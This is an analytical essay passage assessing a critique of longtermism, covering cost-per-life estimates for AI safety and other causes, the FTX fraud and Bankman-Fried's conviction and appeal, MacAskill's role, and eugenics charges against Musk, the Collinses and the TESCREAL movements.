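The more serious complaint is that this money could have helped people alive now, for example by buying bednets. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, once warned against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Torres reports in Current Affairs that Singer called this harsh language for donations to the global poor. Reich and Manuali cite a 2019 draft of a paper in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in evaluating actions we can often begin by ignoring all the effects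 of the first hundred or even thousand years. Donors who followed this literally would have little left for fighting malaria. Greaves and MacAskill cut the passage from a later draft, and MacAskill told a reporter that they had worried it would mislead readers.

In practice, effective altruists didn't follow it. Crary writes that the money directed by groups in the movement grew to over $400 million a year before FTX failed. Balwit, replying to Torres's 2021 essays, put longtermist spending at roughly $200 million a year. These are separate estimates, so they support only the loose conclusion that about half of the money was going to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Balwit also argued that longtermists are deciding where a little extra money would do the most good, not how to divide all the world's resources. Philanthropists alone already gave $5 billion to $9 billion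 a year to work on climate change, by her figures, and the world spent about $60 billion a year on ice cream.

### Counting only people now alive

A donor can also worry about AI and pandemics without being a longtermist. Reich and Manuali argue that concern for the current generation and the near future is enough to reach the same conclusions as MacAskill. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have made this case for government spending, arguing that the kind of cost-benefit analysis governments already use for other risks to their citizens supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

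The estimates in Greaves and MacAskill make a rough check possible. Suppose that the only lives at stake are those of the eight billion or so people alive today, and that a catastrophe would kill all of them. Dividing the money spent by the expected number of lives saved gives these costs:

| Use of the money | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| Bednets | $4,000 |
| AI safety, if the risk this century is 0.1 percent | $12,500 |
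| AI safety, if the risk this century is 5 percent | $250 |
| Preventing extinction by pandemic | about $60 million |
| Detecting asteroids | about $40 billion |

Reich and Manuali's claim holds for only some of MacAskill's priorities. On these figures, asteroid detection makes sense only if one counts a vast number of future people. The pandemic figure, which looks almost as bad, leaves out most of the benefit because it counts only a pandemic that kills everyone. The same vaccines and early warning systems would also save lives in pandemics that kill millions, which are much more likely.

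AI safety costs about three times as much per life saved as bednets on the cautious estimate of the risk. At 5 percent, the median survey answer, it is far cheaper. Thorstad's doubts about the size of the future don't affect this calculation, which leaves out future people. But it relies on the same guess as before about how many AI catastrophes the money would prevent. It also assumes that the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill people alive today, and one in the 2090s would come too late for most of them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on existential risk, speculated in 2021 that superintelligent AI would present such a risk "in the next 10 or 50 years", according to Current Affairs. If 10 years is right, nearly everyone now alive is at risk.

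### What midtermism would fund

Watson's midtermism would also count the next few generations, who will have to live on "a severely damaged planet". If those generations add 12 billion people, the cautious estimate for AI safety falls to about $5,000 per life, close to the cost of saving a life with bednets. If the risk is 5 percent, the estimate falls to $100 per life.

A midtermist could therefore support AI safety along with bednets, cash transfers, clean energy and vaccine research. MacAskill would welcome most of this. In a New York Times essay that Bramble quotes, he called moving off carbon "a win-win for both the near and the long term", and he said the same of preventing pandemics, controlling AI and reducing the risk of nuclear war.

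The two views differ over projects whose benefits come late. A midtermist would have no reason to pay for a trust fund that pays out in five hundred years, or for coal reserves meant for the survivors of a distant collapse. A midtermist also wouldn't support a settlement on Mars as insurance against extinction in the far future, although Watson would like to see people living there, and would ignore a nuclear waste dump that was certain to start leaking in the year 2500.

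The waste dump is a problem for Watson because she gives no reason for caring about the next few generations and not the ones after them. The broken glass in MacAskill's essay would cut a child just as badly in 2500. She could borrow a reason from MacAskill, who, according to Bramble, thinks people should give extra weight to the interests of their contemporaries because they have special ties to them and have benefited from them. Bramble doubts that such reasons exist. If those ties weaken gradually from one generation to the next, Watson wouldn't need a cutoff. She could care a little about the people living near the dump and much more about the woman in Mumbai.

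## Billionaire money, the FTX fraud and eugenics

Much of Watson's video is about what Bankman-Fried and other rich men have done. She says that Bankman-Fried's beliefs "resulted in him scamming billions of dollars from people" and that longtermists have "dabbled in eugenics".

### What happened to the customers' money

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. Customers deposited money to trade and paid a fee on each trade, and FTX was supposed to keep their deposits safe. Bankman-Fried also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that the exchange's software let Alameda, unlike any other customer, withdraw far more than it had deposited. The extra money belonged to the other customers.

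When crypto prices fell in 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and dated Bankman-Fried on and off, told the jury he instructed her to repay them from customer deposits, according to Bitcoin Magazine. She also hid the money taken from customers by preparing a balance sheet that put Alameda's liabilities at about $10 billion instead of $15 billion, BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. In November, doubts about Alameda's finances became public, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX turned out to be $8 billion short.

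Watson wrongly calls FTX a "crypto pyramid scheme". Members of a pyramid scheme pay to join and make money by recruiting others. FTX earned real trading fees, and its customers didn't have to recruit anyone. It wasn't really a Ponzi scheme either, because the organiser of a Ponzi scheme pays early investors supposed profits out of later investors' money. Embezzlement is a better word for what Bankman-Fried did. The mistake doesn't hurt her argument much, since she is right that he took billions by fraud.

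The jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts on 2 November 2023, according to the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Verdict Proceedings* (2023). Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, about the total his victims lost. Customers lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

The bankruptcy court valued FTX customers' claims at the prices of 11 November 2022, when the crypto market was very low. Most customers have since got that amount back. Payments had reached 105 percent of approved customer claims by the summer of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). A customer with one bitcoin on FTX had a claim of about $17,000 and would have received about $18,000. By December 2024, a bitcoin cost more than $100,000.

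Bankman-Fried says the repayments prove that FTX was solvent all along. This didn't persuade the appeals court, which upheld his conviction on 12 June 2026. As the crypto critic Molly White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, lying to people to get their money is fraud even if they lose nothing in the end. Some of his investments did very well, especially a stake in the AI company Anthropic, which helped to pay for the refunds, but the judges called this "irrelevant". In this respect, fraud law works like a side constraint, because a good result doesn't excuse the lie.

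Kaplan had already refused him a new trial in April, as Bloomberg reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). In September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the government's reply was due on 16 November. He has also applied to President Trump for a pardon. Oddly, as White points out, he asked for the kind that follows a completed sentence, which would restore his right to vote but not release him from prison. He still says he is innocent, and he repeated this in an October prison interview with The Economist, which McKay describes in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please* (2026).

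### Was MacAskill his mentor?

MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and cared mostly about animal welfare. Over lunch, MacAskill suggested "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and gave away a large part of his pay. In 2017 he worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and then started Alameda with help from others in the movement.

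In February 2022, FTX's charitable foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. Beckstead, whose dissertation Torres had attacked, ran the foundation, and Balwit, who had defended him, joined the fund's staff. That March, MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter, and offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

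"Mentor" is a fair word for MacAskill's role in 2012, when he gave Bankman-Fried, then a student, the plan that shaped his career. The word would mislead viewers who took it to mean that MacAskill guided the business, and no evidence has emerged that he knew about the theft. His text to Musk is worse for him than anything in Watson's video, because he was vouching for Bankman-Fried despite having reason to be careful about him. Several of Alameda's early managers had quit in 2018 over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm, and TIME reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement, including MacAskill.

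### How much went to good causes

Watson imagines a believer asking who cares about the customers' losses "if that money was funneled into pandemic preparedness". Very little of the money went to that cause. By the end of June 2022, the Future Fund reported about $132 million in grants and investments for all its causes, including AI safety, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism, which is less than 2 percent of the missing $8 billion. One of the larger sums for pandemics was up to $10 million for a company working on a Covid vaccine that would protect against every variant.

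The appeals court wrote that Bankman-Fried spent customers' money on "real estate, political contributions, and investments", according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. Watson says he made the political donations to keep the scam going. That can't be the whole explanation, because a political committee he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon on a promise to prevent pandemics but lost the primary.

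Even the charitable donations didn't all last. After the bankruptcy, FTX's new management set about recovering them for customers, as CoinDesk (2023) reported.

### Whether the philosophy caused the fraud

Bankman-Fried explained his attitude to risk on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2022. He argued that someone who wants money for himself has less use for each extra million, but that doing good has no such limit: "More good is more good." He concluded that a donor should be "really trying to hit home runs", a remark quoted in The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026).

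According to Philanthropy Daily, Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried would flip a coin that made the world twice as good if it came up heads and destroyed it if it came up tails. Suppose the coin has a 51 percent chance of heads. Each flip then raises the expected value by 2 percent, so someone who cares only about expected value should keep flipping. After ten flips, the chance that the world still exists is about one in 840. Ellison said he ran his businesses in a similar spirit, and Michigan Public (2023) reported her example of a coin flip on which he would risk $10 million for the chance to win slightly more.

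But a person can take reckless risks without stealing. To commit fraud, Bankman-Fried also had to stop treating honesty as binding, and Ellison testified that he did. She said he was a utilitarian who thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his moral framework, according to Fortune (2023). *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says* (Katersky, 2023) reports her saying that his view made her "more willing to do things like lie or steal over time".

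This is the best evidence for Watson's claim. The witness had pleaded guilty and had an interest in blaming her boss, but prosecutors mainly needed her to explain where the money went, so she had little to gain by inventing a moral philosophy for him. She later served 14 months of a two-year sentence.

Days after the collapse, however, Bankman-Fried agreed in messages to a reporter that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". Futurism contrasted this admission with Ellison's testimony. If the admission is true, his philosophy improved his public image but explains little about the crime. He had just been lying to his customers, so it is hard to know how much to believe him. He had also given away much of his salary years before the fraud, which suggests that his ethics were not entirely a front.

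In a statement on 11 November 2022, MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried had committed fraud, he had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. MacAskill added that Bankman-Fried had gained goodwill from ideas MacAskill had spent his career promoting: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." In interviews in 2024, MacAskill doubted that Bankman-Fried had made any careful calculation, because the fraud was a terrible bet even for someone who cared only about results: it was likely to come out, and it did great damage to the causes Bankman-Fried wanted to fund.

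That is probably right, but it doesn't clear the philosophy of blame. Someone who will break any rule when he thinks the benefits outweigh the harms will go wrong if he miscalculates or doesn't bother to calculate, while someone who refused to steal wouldn't have depended on the calculation.

"Resulted in" is still too strong. Bernie Madoff ran a much longer fraud that had nothing to do with moral philosophy, and thousands of effective altruists have not committed fraud. Utilitarianism as Bankman-Fried understood it probably made the crime easier to excuse. Longtermism seems to have mattered less, since Ellison, according to press reports of her testimony, talked about utility and rules, not future generations. It may have added to the pressure to make money, because a donor who hopes to protect trillions of people can always use more.

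### Musk, Epstein and the "hipster eugenicists"

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children or which children they have. Governments once pursued it by sterilising people against their will. Some critics also use the word when parents choose among embryos by genetic test, which involves no coercion. Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, and it becomes eugenic when its supporters care mostly about who has them.

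Musk has the clearest link to MacAskill. In August 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future* on Twitter as "a close match for my philosophy". As Watson says, he constantly warns about population collapse, and the known number of his children has risen from ten to at least 14. A former associate told a reporter anonymously that Musk believed wealth was closely tied to IQ and urged the rich men he knew to have as many children as possible. This gives some support to Watson's claim that such men think success is in their genes. But she also says Musk had children as the next best thing to living forever, though he told an interviewer in March 2022 that people shouldn't try to live much longer, because a society whose members never died would stop changing.

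Watson's claims about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, come from a 2019 New York Times report. Epstein had told scientists and others that he hoped to father children with 20 women at a time at his ranch in New Mexico, and had talked about freezing his head and penis. The Times found no evidence that he carried out the plan for the ranch. He was interested in transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance human beings. But he doesn't belong in the argument, because he isn't known to have supported longtermism, which few people outside philosophy had heard of when he died in August 2019.

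The "hipster eugenicists" are Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple who used genetic tests to choose among their embryos. They hope that each of their descendants will have at least eight children for 11 generations. The eleventh generation would then number about 8.6 billion, more than everyone now alive, assuming that no descendants have children with each other. The couple present their pronatalism as an extension of longtermism and effective altruism. The day after FTX filed for bankruptcy, Simone Collins wrote to a reporter that their "faction" was now "100X more likely" to become dominant within effective altruism.

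That hasn't happened, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a longtermist funder that Jaan Tallinn largely finances, did give a grant to the couple's organisation, Pronatalist.org. The couple are by far the best of Watson's three examples.

### The academic version of the charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, joined Torres in making a broader case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym covers seven movements:

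- transhumanism
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to new kinds of minds spreading through space
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will transform the world
- rationalism, a community that tries to reason more accurately
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a history going back to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, was a leading British eugenicist and popularised the word "transhumanism". In their view, the movements inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence, and now use the promise of a future utopia to justify building AI systems that harm people already badly off.

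Bostrom is longtermism's strongest link to eugenics. In a 2002 paper, he listed among existential risks the possibility that "intellectually talented individuals" would have too few children, although he thought other developments would make the problem irrelevant. In January 2023, a month after Watson's video, he apologised for a 1996 email in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people.

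Critics of the TESCREAL idea reply that people can hold some of the seven beliefs without the others. Someone can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman, for example. Gebru and Torres group the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development because he expects it to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths. The two men share some assumptions, such as that AI will soon change the world enormously, but this is little evidence that either is a eugenicist.

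Shared history is weak evidence in any case. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation, which scientists still use. It matters more whether longtermists still rank people this way.

In a passage of his book that Watson could have used, MacAskill worries that falling birth rates will leave the world with too few researchers. Technology could then stagnate while humanity faces dangers it can't yet defend against. He mentions cloning or genetically engineering people with "Einstein-level research abilities" as one possible way to make up for a smaller population. Most people would call that eugenics, at least in the broad sense, but he doesn't propose a programme, and he doesn't want any group to outbreed another. He thinks that having children can do good, but says that nobody should scold people who choose not to and that governments shouldn't limit contraception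 or abortion.

### When it matters who pays

A fraudster's donations can't make longtermism false, and Musk's praise doesn't count against the book's arguments. Followers' behavior is better evidence of how safely people can live by a view, especially one meant to guide their decisions. But a few famous followers are weak evidence unless we also know something about how everyone else who holds the view behaves.

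A movement's dependence on one donor is also a fair concern. The people best placed to question Bankman-Fried often had projects he might fund. His money gave a few advisers great influence over which ideas about the future got staff, offices and publicity. On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, MacAskill and the Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.
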